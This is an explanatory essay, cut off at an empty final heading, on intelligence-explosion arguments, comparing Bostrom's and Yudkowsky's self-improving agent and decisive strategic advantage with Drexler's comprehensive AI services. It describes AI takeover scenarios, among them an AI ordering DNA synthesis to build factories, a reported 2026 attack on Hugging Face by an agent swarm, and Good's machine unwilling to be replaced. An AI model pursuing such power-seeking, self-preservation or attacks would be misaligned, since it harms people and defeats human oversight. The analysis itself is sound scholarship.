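# Intelligence explosions and the value of self-modifying agents

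## What the argument is about

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do so much of the research on AI that it advances much faster than it did under human researchers. The statistician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, expected one to begin once people used a good enough machine to design a better machine. Later writers on AI risk, including Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, developed a version in which a single system improves itself until nobody can compete with it. Eric Drexler (2019) disputes that version in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argues that a development process made up of many AI systems can do the same research, and that someone who already has such a process would gain little from a machine that rewrites itself.

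Suppose a program on a company's servers can read and change its own source code. It finds a better way to learn from data, installs it and restarts, and the new version finds the next change sooner. After hundreds of rounds, little of the original remains, and the program alone chose every change. Now suppose instead that in a laboratory, one AI system searches for better network designs, another develops training algorithms, another builds tests to evaluate new models, and another lays out chips. Staff read the results and decide what to train. The resulting model takes over some of these jobs and does them better, so the next model arrives sooner.

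Both arrangements contain a feedback loop, and either might run very fast, but only the program that rewrites itself is a self-modifying agent. The dispute is about whether such a program would be of any use to the people who run the laboratory.

### Good's argument

The famous version of the argument comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to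 keep it under control. Vernor Vinge repeats the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and complains that Good did not pursue its most disturbing consequences.

Taken strictly, the premises imply only one better machine. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that the explosion depends on an unstated repetition, in which one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the last. The argument does not specify how much better each AI is or how long each step takes.

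In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good explained that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Some later authors reserve the word for growth that reaches infinity in a finite time, which is a far stronger claim. Good also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that there was none, and he guessed that the machines would arrive in 1978. The date was badly wrong, but this does little harm to the argument, which is about what would follow if such a machine existed.

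A machine that rewrites itself hardly appears in Good's versions of the argument. In the 1959 version, people put the machine to work. In 1962, the plan was to educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. By 1965, Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones. The feedback runs from each machine to its successor. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also interprets Good as describing feedback in technological development, not necessarily one program working on its own code.

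### Agents, services and self-modification

An agent is a system that pursues a goal by acting, observing what happened and acting again. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 recent papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) count a language model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and a memory, but not when someone calls it once. They use the term "harness" for everything around the model that turns it into an agent (instructions, tools, memory and the code that runs the loop).

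A service is a bounded task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. Drexler's standard example is translation, where the task ends once the system has produced the translated text. Building a translation system is also a bounded task, so it can be a service too. If a collection of services includes developing new ones, it can grow to cover any task that someone wants done. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, and counts it as a form of general intelligence even though no single system in it has to be general.

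Drexler's position can sound more extreme than it is because agents and services overlap. A system that drives a car is an agent that provides a service, and Drexler expects people to build many such agents. He argues against what he calls the AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent, a single system with broad abilities and goals in the world that transforms itself. Here, a strongly self-modifying agent is a goal-directed system that chooses to replace the machinery it uses to learn and decide, with no fixed limit on the changes.

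Self-modification is easy to confuse with other ways in which AI gets better. Suppose a company sells a coding assistant. If the assistant rewrites the code in its own harness that decides how it plans and checks its work, then restarts from the new version, it has modified itself, because the same system makes the change and undergoes it. If the assistant instead writes the training code for a new model, which the company then trains and sells, it has built a successor and is itself unchanged. If the company gathers records from a million users' sessions and retrains the model on them, the company's training process makes the change, not the assistant. Customers may notice no difference between the three, since in each case a better assistant replaces the old one.

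Whether to call a process "self modification" depends a little on where one draws the boundary of the system. Drexler grants that the term may be natural when new code automatically replaces old code and it is convenient to treat the process as internal. He objects to taking self modification as the default model of improvement.

Even the assistant that rewrites its harness isn't necessarily strongly self-modifying. If the company runs every edit against a fixed set of tests and rejects those that fail, the tests limit what the assistant can become. Chen and colleagues call this bounded self-refinement, and contrast it with an open-ended process that also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement. Existing programs such as Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite their own code, but nearly all the papers in the survey are about the bounded kind. Laboratories may also be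 doing unpublished work that a count of papers would miss.

Recursive improvement, the broadest of these terms, means that AI helps to build better AI, which helps to build still better AI, and so on. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines it in nearly those words and adds that the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is purely structural, meaning that the process feeds back on itself, whatever any one system in it does. Ord uses the phrase just as broadly, to cover both an AI that improves its own files and one that builds an entirely new system, whether the gains explode, speed up progress by some multiple or soon fizzle out. So all three versions of the coding assistant can be part of recursive improvement.

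*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explicitly states that a self-improvement loop requires the gains from one cycle to add to the capacity for further gains. If a laboratory's AI systems write most of its code but its research gets no faster or better as a result, the laboratory has automated some work without closing the loop.

### Two meanings of instrumental value

Drexler claims that strongly self-modifying agents "lose their instrumental value" as AI advances, even while they become easier to build. Something has instrumental value if it is useful as a means to someone's ends, and Drexler means the ends of the people who would build, buy or use the agent. He also means marginal value, which is what the agent adds for someone who already has the alternatives. For example, a traveller who greatly benefits from having one translator gains very little from a second of the same quality.

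The literature on AI risk also uses "value" to mean value to the agent itself. Bostrom's "convergent instrumental goals" are aims such as self-preservation, improving one's own thinking and acquiring resources. These would help with so many final goals that very different agents might adopt them. Self-modification can therefore be useful to the agent whether or not it benefits anyone else.

Self-modification can be valuable to an agent even if buyers have no use for it. Imagine that every firm buys services and none sees a reason to commission a self-modifying agent, but a hobbyist builds one for fun. That agent may have plenty to gain from improving itself. This would not refute Drexler, whose claim was about demand. He also doesn't claim that weak demand would make the agent harmless. He thinks someone will probably build AGI unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want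 to see it built.

Good had already encountered the difference in 1962. He wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to design a much better machine to replace itself, and he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. In this scenario, people want a better machine and would be content with a successor. They resort to self-modification only because the machine has an interest in its own survival and letting it grow secures its cooperation. A process with no such interest would not need this incentive. Good did not draw that conclusion, but it is close to the one Drexler reached almost sixty years later.

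### Three questions and four positions

Whether AI research accelerates when AI does it is a question about research, and one can ask it without mentioning agents. Better systems may find the next improvement faster, or the remaining improvements may get harder to find at least as quickly as the systems get better. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers remain divided over this and many reject the idea of an explosion altogether.

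Another question is whether the improvement takes place inside one agent or across many systems and the people who run them. The answer depends partly on where we draw the boundary, since we could call a whole laboratory an agent. Good noticed this problem too, writing that if his machines communicated closely enough, it would be a matter of definition whether there was one machine or several. The more substantive question, however we draw that boundary, is whether the whole pursues goals of its own and chooses its own changes. Drexler thinks that a pool of services need not do so, but he concedes that no bright line separates agents from non-agents, and that closely coupled services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended.

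The last question is whether a strongly self-modifying agent would still be valuable to someone who already had capable AI services. Knowing where improvement takes place does not settle this. A company could do all its AI research with bounded services and still want, as a product, an agent that runs a business for years and modifies itself as conditions change.

Four positions recur in the debate, and they combine the answers differently. The classic position is that a self-improving agent could gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The philosopher David Thorstad takes the sceptical position in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, where he doubts that machine intelligence would keep growing at the rates an explosion requires.

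| Position | Does AI research by AI accelerate? | Does the improvement sit inside one agent? | Would someone with capable services still gain from building a self-modifying agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive advantage (Bostrom, Yudkowsky) | Yes, and perhaps very fast | Yes, in the usual scenario | Yes, if the agent outruns the services |
| Services (Drexler) | It could, with no obvious limit | No, many systems share it | Hardly |
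| Agents keep their value | Either answer fits | Not necessarily | Yes, where bounded services do the job badly |
| Improvement slows (Thorstad) | Not for long enough | Not the point at issue | Not the point at issue |

The classic position and Drexler's differ in the last column partly because they assume different worlds. Drexler notes that in the usual scenario, people confront a self-improving agent when no other AI has comparable ability. Such an agent would obviously be worth a great deal to whoever controls it. His own claim is about a world where the services came first, so much of the disagreement depends on which world one expects.

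Someone who thinks that agents keep their value can agree with Drexler about everything except the last column. Drexler writes that people will want AI systems that plan and act in the world, which supports part of the case for agents. But he thinks stable agents will be enough, with a separate development process upgrading them from time to time. The disagreement is about whether some valuable work needs an agent that can modify itself while it works.

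Thorstad's doubts apply to both sides of the dispute over agents. He states the hypothesis he attacks in terms of self-improving agents, but one of his main reasons for doubting it is that good ideas become harder to find as research goes on. If so, progress would slow for a laboratory full of AI services as well as for a program that rewrites itself.

Drexler is therefore not a sceptic about intelligence explosions. He calls the feedback process behind them "quite general and plausible" and says that its mechanisms are already in operation. He complains that people who tie an explosion to self-improving agents have encouraged complacency about how soon very capable AI might come. He accepts that automated AI research could put the leading developer far enough ahead of the next one to have a decisive strategic advantage. But he denies that self-transforming agents have any natural part in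 the process. In his view, AI development could produce such agents but does not need them as components, so if he is right, an explosion could be well under way in a laboratory where no system had ever changed its own code.

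## Why a self-improving agent might gain a decisive advantage

The scenario that Drexler rejects ends with a single AI system able to control the world. It starts with something much milder, a machine that is about as good as people at designing AI. Bostrom gives the fullest account of how one could lead to the other in *Superintelligence* (2014), but he doesn't lay the argument out in steps. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a critical review, complains that the book often leaves its conclusions implicit, and supplies numbered premises that begin with the arrival of superintelligence. Much of the disagreement concerns what happens before that, so a fuller reconstruction begins earlier:

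1. An AI system becomes as good as people at designing AI.
2. It uses this skill to improve its own design.
3. Each improvement makes the next one easier or quicker.
4. The system therefore pulls far ahead of every rival.
5. Its general ability gives it power over the world.
6. It has a reason to use that power.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues that machines will reach human ability and that each can then design a better one. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks whether each gain leads to further gains and sketches how a machine might turn them into physical power. Bostrom covers all of these steps and makes most of the case that one system would outpace its rivals and be willing to exploit its lead.

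### Whether each machine can design a better one

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than anybody. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. He sets aside "defeaters", which are things that stop a capable system from using its ability to create others, such as a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban.

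Chalmers has two main arguments that AI will arrive. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without forethought, so people, who can plan ahead, should produce it much faster. In 2010, he thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

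The move from AI to AI+ depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't extend the method to produce geniuses, and a more accurate simulation of a brain is only a better copy of the same brain. A learning algorithm is extendible because engineers can improve it or train the system for longer. Current AI systems come from machine learning, so this part of the argument looks stronger now than it did when he wrote it.

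For the last step, Chalmers turns Good's reasoning into a proof by induction. AI₁ is the first machine more intelligent than its creator, and δ is the gap between them. If every machine in the series can create a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself, then AI₁ creates AI₂, AI₂ creates AI₃, and the series eventually passes whatever level counts as superintelligence. Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times, so that the steps don't shrink relative to the distance that remains.

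The proof depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the series passes a hundred times human intelligence after 49 generations. But Chalmers also describes a case in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that series is still more intelligent than the last, but the gains add up to only about 21%, so the series never reaches superintelligence.

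The thesis could fail if returns diminish, if intelligence has a ceiling, or if more intelligent systems aren't better designers. Chalmers replies that it would be enough for the thesis to hold for a hundred steps within one suitable class of machines, rather than forever or for every possible system. This makes the thesis much easier to believe, but it's still a claim about how design ability behaves in real systems, which the induction can't establish.

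Even if every step of Chalmers's argument holds, his conclusion is weaker than Bostrom's. His machines create successors, so none of them has to modify itself. He concludes that there will be superintelligence, which is compatible with many superintelligent systems controlled by different groups.

### How fast the gains could come

A series of better machines could take centuries, so Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines think faster without becoming more intelligent. He quotes Yudkowsky's version from 1996, in which computing speed doubles every two years of the researchers' subjective time. Once the researchers are programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year because they now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. An unlimited number of doublings would fit into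 four years. Chalmers grants that physical limits would stop the doublings, but he sees no reason to think that human brains are close to those limits.

Bostrom's rate equation is more general, since it covers improvement of any kind:

dI/dt = O / R

The left side is the rate at which the system's intelligence, *I*, improves. *O* is optimization power, the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system. *R* is recalcitrance, the amount of effort a given improvement requires. *Timing and takeoff (75-80)*, a set of study notes on the book, describes recalcitrance as the inverse of responsiveness.

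Effort can come from people or from the system. In an invented example, people contribute 10 units of effort a year, and the system contributes a number of units equal to its intelligence, which starts at 1. Recalcitrance is constant, so each unit of improvement always takes 10 units of effort. At first, the system improves by 1.1 units a year, almost entirely through human work. After about six years, its intelligence reaches 10 and it contributes as much as the people do. Bostrom calls this point the crossover, because from then on the system's own work is the main cause of its improvement. The next ten units take about four years, the ten after that about three, and the ten after that a little over two. Since the effort needed for each improvement stays the same, growth accelerates only because the system contributes more and more work, and in time the curve becomes exponential.

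Suppose recalcitrance falls as the system improves, so that doubling its intelligence halves the effort needed for the next unit. Ignoring the human contribution, growth is then proportional to the square of intelligence, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months, and infinitely many doublings would take two years in total. Yudkowsky's computers follow the same pattern. *From AGI to ASI* calls this growth hyperbolic and predicts that in any finite system, friction would bend the curve into an S-shape long before it reached infinity.

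The equation is equally compatible with no takeoff. If recalcitrance rises exactly as fast as the system's own effort, the system improves by the same amount each year, and if it rises faster, progress slows down, as Thorstad expects. Chalmers also points out that if an argument of this kind succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. So "exponential growth in intelligence" means little without a scale on which a doubling corresponds to something people care about. The equation is best read as a way to organise the question, and predicting a fast takeoff requires separate reasons to think that *O* will be high and *R* low.

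Bostrom gives several reasons why an AI might improve quickly. He expects the effort put into a promising system to grow as it attracts money and talent, unless people deliberately prevent this. Recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, might be low because a new system could expand onto large amounts of existing hardware or read the whole internet at machine speed. It might also be low because one missing insight had held everything else back. An AI could then "leapfrog from below to radically above human level" as soon as someone supplied the insight. People may also not notice how quickly a system is improving while it still looks stupid by human standards.

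Cheap hardware and unread text would give a sudden boost only to a system that reached human level without using them, and developers have since used both on the way to that level. According to *From AGI to ASI*, investment in computing hardware for AI has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade, and current language models can take in several books in seconds and have shown that they can memorise large parts of the internet. Current systems have therefore already gained much of what an AI can gain from fast reading. A late insight could still cause a sudden jump. *From AGI to ASI* considers true changes of paradigm close to impossible to predict, which doesn't rule out such a jump but gives little reason to expect one.

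### What nuclear piles and hominid brains suggest

Yudkowsky describes the same uncertainty in terms of what he calls returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI uses its mental work to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which let it do more mental work that it can reinvest in the same way. He asks whether each round yields more mental work than it used.

He illustrates this with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team produced in Chicago in 1942. Whether such a reaction grows depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. The reaction dies down if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006 and doubled in intensity every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out with a delay.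 With the same *k* but no delayed neutrons, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Three scenarios for AI correspond to different values of *k*:

- With *k* below 1, AI fizzles. Good ideas get so hard to find that a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one.
- With *k* slightly above 1, AI speeds up the economy but no one system matters much. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who has predicted that the world economy would double every month to every year.
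- With *k* well above 1, and returns that arrive quickly, a single AI races ahead. It can rewrite its software or buy or steal more hardware without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

The pile shows why a small difference in returns, or in how long they take to arrive, could determine whether a process is manageable or uncontrollable. It doesn't show which kind AI is, and Yudkowsky says he intends no argument by analogy. Fermi could calculate in advance that the pile would go critical between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, but nobody can do a similar calculation for minds. Yudkowsky adds that, unlike uranium, an intelligent system would look for ways around an obstacle. On the other hand, the pile had billions of similar atoms left to split, while a researcher can't make the same discovery twice and has to find another one.

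Yudkowsky uses human evolution to estimate the returns. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If intelligence became exponentially harder to improve, we would expect the later step to have taken far longer. Humans then invented agriculture, science and computers, but could never use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make the equivalent improvements to itself, so Yudkowsky expects its growth to be much steeper than ours.

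He also argues that a designer has an advantage over evolution because evolution lacks foresight. A mutation usually spreads only if it helps its carriers straight away, whereas an engineer can make five changes that are useless until all five are in place. If evolution kept finding improvements despite this limit, a process that can plan might find them more easily. Chalmers uses the same fact to support the more modest conclusion that people can build AI at all.

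This is evidence against the idea that intelligence gets drastically harder to improve around the human level. But Yudkowsky calls his short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", and it has important gaps. It measures selection in years, but the amount of selection also depended on how many hominids there were and how strongly their environment favoured intelligence. The evidence is also about brains, and engineers who work on neural networks may find different improvements easy or hard.

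Another problem is that individual brains were only part of what made humans capable. *From AGI to ASI* attributes much of our recent progress to the division of labour and to culture, the knowledge and tools that people pass on to each other. It argues that Einstein, even with every physics book at hand, could not have derived general relativity if he had had to spend his days farming or hunting. The human record therefore suggests that intelligence can grow very fast, but it supports growth across a society at least as much as growth within one brain.

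### From a lead to world domination

A decisive strategic advantage is relative, so an agent that improves rapidly gains no advantage over rivals that improve just as quickly. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology might not be sufficient to dominate the world today even if it would have been in the year 1000. It adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the dominant agent might also have to be safe from any attack that others could launch, then or later. An AI could therefore cause a catastrophe without having a decisive strategic advantage.

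Bostrom's case for a decisive advantage is mainly about timing. In a fast takeoff, a project with a lead of a few months might have a superintelligence before any other project is close to having one. *Superintelligence* suggests that this could be enough time to stop the competing projects and establish a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world with a single decision-maker at the top. A slow takeoff would give the others time to catch up. The argument thus depends heavily on the returns that Yudkowsky tries to estimate.

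A superintelligent program would need some way to affect the physical world. In Yudkowsky's fast scenario, the AI improves its software, takes over more hardware and becomes able to predict how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make peptides to order, some within 72 hours. It uses these custom proteins to build molecular factories, and soon has advanced manufacturing that doesn't depend on human industry.

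Chalmers is more careful about the link between intelligence and power. He separates the self-amplifying ability, which might be skill at programming, from the abilities we care about, such as the capacity to do science, create weapons or take over the world. An explosion in programming skill brings an explosion in these others only if they are correlated with it, which he considers a substantive question for each one. A correlation within one type of system would be enough, and it could be indirect, since a system good at programming might write another that is good at strategy. Yudkowsky's scenario depends on many such correlations holding at once, from software to biochemistry to manufacturing, and on not needing slow experiments along the way.

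An agent that gained a decisive advantage also might not use it. For four years after 1945, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it didn't use them to take over the world. It proposed international control of atomic energy. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the plan collapsed when Stalin recognised that the Western countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union.

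Bostrom replies that many of the things that hold people back would not apply to an AI. People don't like to stake everything they own on a coin toss that might double it, because losing a fortune hurts them more than a second fortune would help. An agent that valued every additional unit of resources equally would take this bet if the odds were slightly better than even. Such an agent might also risk everything on an attempt to take control. Together with Bostrom's point that resources and self-preservation are useful for very many goals, this makes it credible that some agents would use a decisive advantage, but it doesn't imply that all of them would. Yudkowsky also says that whether an AI's great power would be good or bad depends strictly on its goals.

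### One agent, with nothing comparable around it

The argument depends most on the premise that the system pulls far ahead of every rival. This requires that one agent can improve itself while nobody else has a comparable ability. Otherwise, there may be no winner even if the reasoning about feedback is correct.

An industry can pass the crossover without any one system gaining a decisive advantage. Suppose human researchers contribute 10 units of effort, 20 AI systems at 20 companies contribute one unit each, and everyone shares the results. AI then does two thirds of the research, so the industry has passed the crossover and progress may be accelerating. Yet each system does only a thirtieth of the research, and none gets ahead of the others. For a decisive advantage, a single system's work on itself has to outweigh what everyone else can do, and the results have to stay with that system.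 Bostrom's equation is the same in both cases because *I* can stand for the ability of one program or of a whole industry.

Chalmers doesn't address whether one system would end up alone at the top. Yudkowsky does, though he frames his general question broadly enough to cover "a global population of AIs" and uses the word "agency" to include well-coordinated groups. In his scenario with the highest returns, the first system to achieve sustained returns wins because it can improve itself immediately without help from the rest of the economy. In his intermediate scenario, seven billion people and their machines contribute far more to AI research than any one AI does, which is where Hanson's case against a single winner starts.

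In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI cracks protein structure prediction only after improving itself enormously, which gives it an ability that nobody else has. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program that can't improve itself, reached a very high level at this task in 2020. DeepMind published the code and a large database of predictions, so biologists everywhere would already have the tool by the time a later AI mastered protein folding. Earlier systems can therefore remove advantages that, in the original argument, only the first self-improving agent would have. This is only one example, though, and a superintelligence might have many other abilities that no specialised tool offered.

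The premise would be more plausible if a single missing insight separated ordinary programs from a self-improving one, because whoever found it could jump ahead while no one else had anything similar. Bostrom's conclusion follows quite naturally in that case. If ability instead rises gradually in many places, the premise is much less plausible and the conclusion doesn't follow naturally.

### How the 2026 versions differ

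Recent warnings about recursive improvement mostly describe a research process that spans many systems, rather than a single agent improving itself. *From AGI to ASI*, by a team largely from Google DeepMind, distinguishes three ways such a process can reinforce itself: AI can produce better code and designs for its successors, it can generate data and tools that later systems reuse, and groups of systems can specialise and use the resources they save for further growth. The team thinks that fully autonomous improvement would have the most dramatic effects, and that weaker feedback loops are arguably already at work.

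Even the superintelligence in this account may be a collective. The team requires it to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and allows it to consist of millions of copies running in parallel. These copies might trade with each other in something like a market. They might also act as one, because AI systems can communicate so quickly that an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. Dividing the work among many systems therefore doesn't guarantee that power stays divided, and a tightly coordinated collective could play the role Bostrom's argument gives to a single agent.

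*From AGI to ASI* also gives a reason to think that others might have something comparable. It conservatively estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, so a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Today's best abilities would then be cheap and widely available. But the paper makes an exception for adversarial situations, in which people may need the latest models. A struggle for world domination is such a situation, so cheap access to older models may not protect anyone from the owner of the newest one.

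In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also describes a process across many systems. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, and that this is starting to happen "across the industry", including at his own company. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, he says the process is not yet fully autonomous. Amodei has unusual access but also a commercial interest in the subject, and his claim about the cause of the acceleration needs independent evidence.

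Amodei does fear something that behaves like a single agent, but he lists it as a separate concern. In July 2026, a swarm of agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, though it would fall well short of complete world domination. His account of the attack doesn't involve the swarm improving its own design. Companies train the better models, and the danger comes from what groups of those models might do, whereas in the classic argument a single agent both improves itself and poses the danger.

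An earlier essay by Amodei is closer to Bostrom's original argument. Quartz describes its central image, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", as millions of AI systems that are smarter than Nobel laureates and coordinate flawlessly. Although there are many systems, so much ability in one place could give them, or whoever controls them, the kind of lead Bostrom had in mind.

Amodei's proposed remedies also assume that self-improvement happens in separate stages. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports that he suggested a possible "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei makes speed limits one of five principles for legislation and writes of a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, reports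 that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to improve the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. A company can impose such a wait because people decide, once a model is finished, whether to use it on its successor. A program that continually rewrote itself, as in the classic scenario, would have no such decision point unless its designers had built one in.

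## Why capable AI services might make self-modifying agents unnecessary

Seven years before Amodei proposed his speed limit, Drexler described AI development as a series of separate stages. He argues that AI research can speed itself up without a self-improving agent, while some people expect AI that improves AI to turn into one almost unavoidably. He also argues that people could get the same benefits from services, probably sooner, while others expect the agent to be so useful that nobody could resist building it.

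### Automating research one task at a time

Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of workshop slides, summarizes the argument in a few questions and answers. AI systems come from research and development, which consists of tasks, and AI automates tasks. Once AI automates the tasks of AI research, the technology improves recursively, eventually leading to comprehensive AI services (CAIS). Drexler writes that the C in CAIS "does the work of" the G in AGI, because a pool of services that can always add another one is as general as a single system that can learn anything.

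If advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up every human task, they will do the same for every part of AI research, because any part that machines can't yet do is a human task. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that every human task can be automated, but anyone who fears a superintelligent agent has already accepted most of that assumption, since such an agent would have to be able to do AI research. The argument doesn't establish when automation will happen, and Drexler says that his model requires no particular pace or order of automation.

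Drexler's examples date from 2017, when researchers were already using AI to search for better network designs, better rules for updating a network during training, and better training settings. In a 2018 talk, he said a senior person at DeepMind had told him that choosing training settings would require human judgement. DeepMind then published a method that chose them better than people did. The searches were narrow, and people still had to define what the programs searched through. Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. Even so, a program that quickly tests and combines people's ideas can speed up research a lot without producing deep ideas.

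The results feed back into the research without any program having to change itself. For example, a better training method also improves the programs that search for network designs. People gradually move from technical work to describing what they want and judging the results. Drexler sees no obvious limit to how much progress each hour of human effort could yield.

Automation can increase progress per hour of human effort more than progress per year, though. Suppose a research project takes 1,000 hours of staff time. If AI takes over 90% of the work, the same staff can run ten projects instead of one, and at 99% they can run a hundred. But each project also needs computing time, which doesn't shrink when the staff do less. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips might be able to run only three or four of those hundred projects at once.

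Drexler argues that people can oversee AI research without slowing it down, which would remove an advantage that an agent working alone might have from never waiting for approval. Participating in the research may slow it down, but people can stay outside the fast loop while they guide the research, by setting goals and assessing results, and monitor it for signs of danger. He also separates basic research from applications. A new training algorithm doesn't affect the outside world until someone builds a product with it, so basic research could run at machine speed while people take their time over the products. This is a good answer if the laboratory contains its research systems well enough that they can't act outside it.

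### The service of developing new services

Drexler argues that general intelligence is the ability to develop new capabilities. People are born knowing neither chemistry nor tax law, but we call them generally intelligent partly because they could learn either. By the same standard, a process for developing AI systems is general if it can produce one for whatever task comes up, even if each system is narrow.

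Suppose a hospital wants a system to schedule its operating theatres. One service interprets the request and asks what to do when an emergency disrupts the timetable. Others propose designs, build the most promising one and test it on last year's records. Once the scheduler is in use, another service monitors the results and collects complaints, which guide the next version. Drexler lists all of these as tasks for advanced AI. The hospital gains a new ability without needing a scheduler that can build schedulers.

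He pictures the arrangement as a space of tasks covered with tiles. Each tile is a service, similar tasks lie close together, and a broader service covers more ground. A request that lands on a tile gets an immediate answer. A request that falls into a gap goes to a system that can train a new model for tasks of that kind, which takes longer and needs data. If that fails, research systems search more widely through possible designs, training methods and datasets. The first person to ask for something unusual therefore waits longer and uses more computing, but their request adds a new tile that later users can use immediately.

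This leads to what we can call the subsumption argument. A self-transforming agent would be useful to its owners because it could acquire new abilities and use them on the owners' behalf. The pool of services can do the same on request, and it can also supply agents, as long as they are stable and have defined tasks. So the pool covers, or "subsumes", everything a self-transforming agent could do for its owners, and Drexler finds it hard to see what adding one would contribute.

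Part of this argument is true by definition. Drexler uses "comprehensive" to mean "general", and he writes that anyone who proposes a service beyond the scope of CAIS has either misunderstood the model or rejected it, perhaps as unfeasible or incoherent. If a critic points to something that only the agent can do, Drexler can reply that a complete pool would do it too. That makes the argument hard to refute, but it limits what we can learn from it about any actual pool, which will have gaps. In his 2018 talk, Drexler compared "comprehensive" to "infinite", as something that services move towards. The practical question is how much of the agent's usefulness a real, incomplete pool would cover, and at what cost.

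### Learning is separable from doing

In the classic picture, a single system both learns and acts, as a person does. Drexler thinks this picture comes from our experience of ourselves. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and a senior engineer intelligent because he can solve hard problems. If a drug stopped the engineer from forming new long-term memories, he would stop learning, but we would still call him intelligent when he solved the next problem. Good and Bostrom defined superhuman intelligence by what a system can do, and Drexler objects that such definitions fail to distinguish the ability to learn from the ability to solve problems.

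Software developers routinely separate learning from doing a task. They train a system and then release a fixed version, which can do its job without learning further. Even in reinforcement learning, rewards shape a system's behaviour during training, and the finished system acts without them. One copy's experience can also help to train all the others, which can receive the result as a download, so a machine doesn't have to learn from its own experience.

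Drexler's standard example of the separation is machine translation. A system translates chemistry textbooks better if it understands chemistry, and novels better if it understands people. An ideal system would know practically everything, but its task would still be only to take in text in one language and produce text in another. Google had already trained a single system to translate between 12 pairs of languages. It represented sentences with the same meaning in similar ways whatever language they came from, which suggests that it had learned something about meaning as well as words.

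Separate programs improve the translator. Some look for better designs, and others train the chosen design, which then does the translating. Developers don't have to write a formal definition of good translation, because training examples and measures of quality guide the search and training. When a better translator is ready, it replaces the old one. The improvement can be recursive, since the programs that look for designs may get better too, but users deal only with a translator that stays the same until the next release.

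Translation is a favourable example, however, because the text contains most of what the system needs and the job ends once the translation exists. Running a company, by contrast, has no natural end, and each decision affects the next. Drexler expects a wide range of tasks to resemble translation, but he says it is an open question how wide. He also argues that systems with bounded tasks have no reason to seek power, which is a separate claim about their goals.

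### Why experience is better pooled

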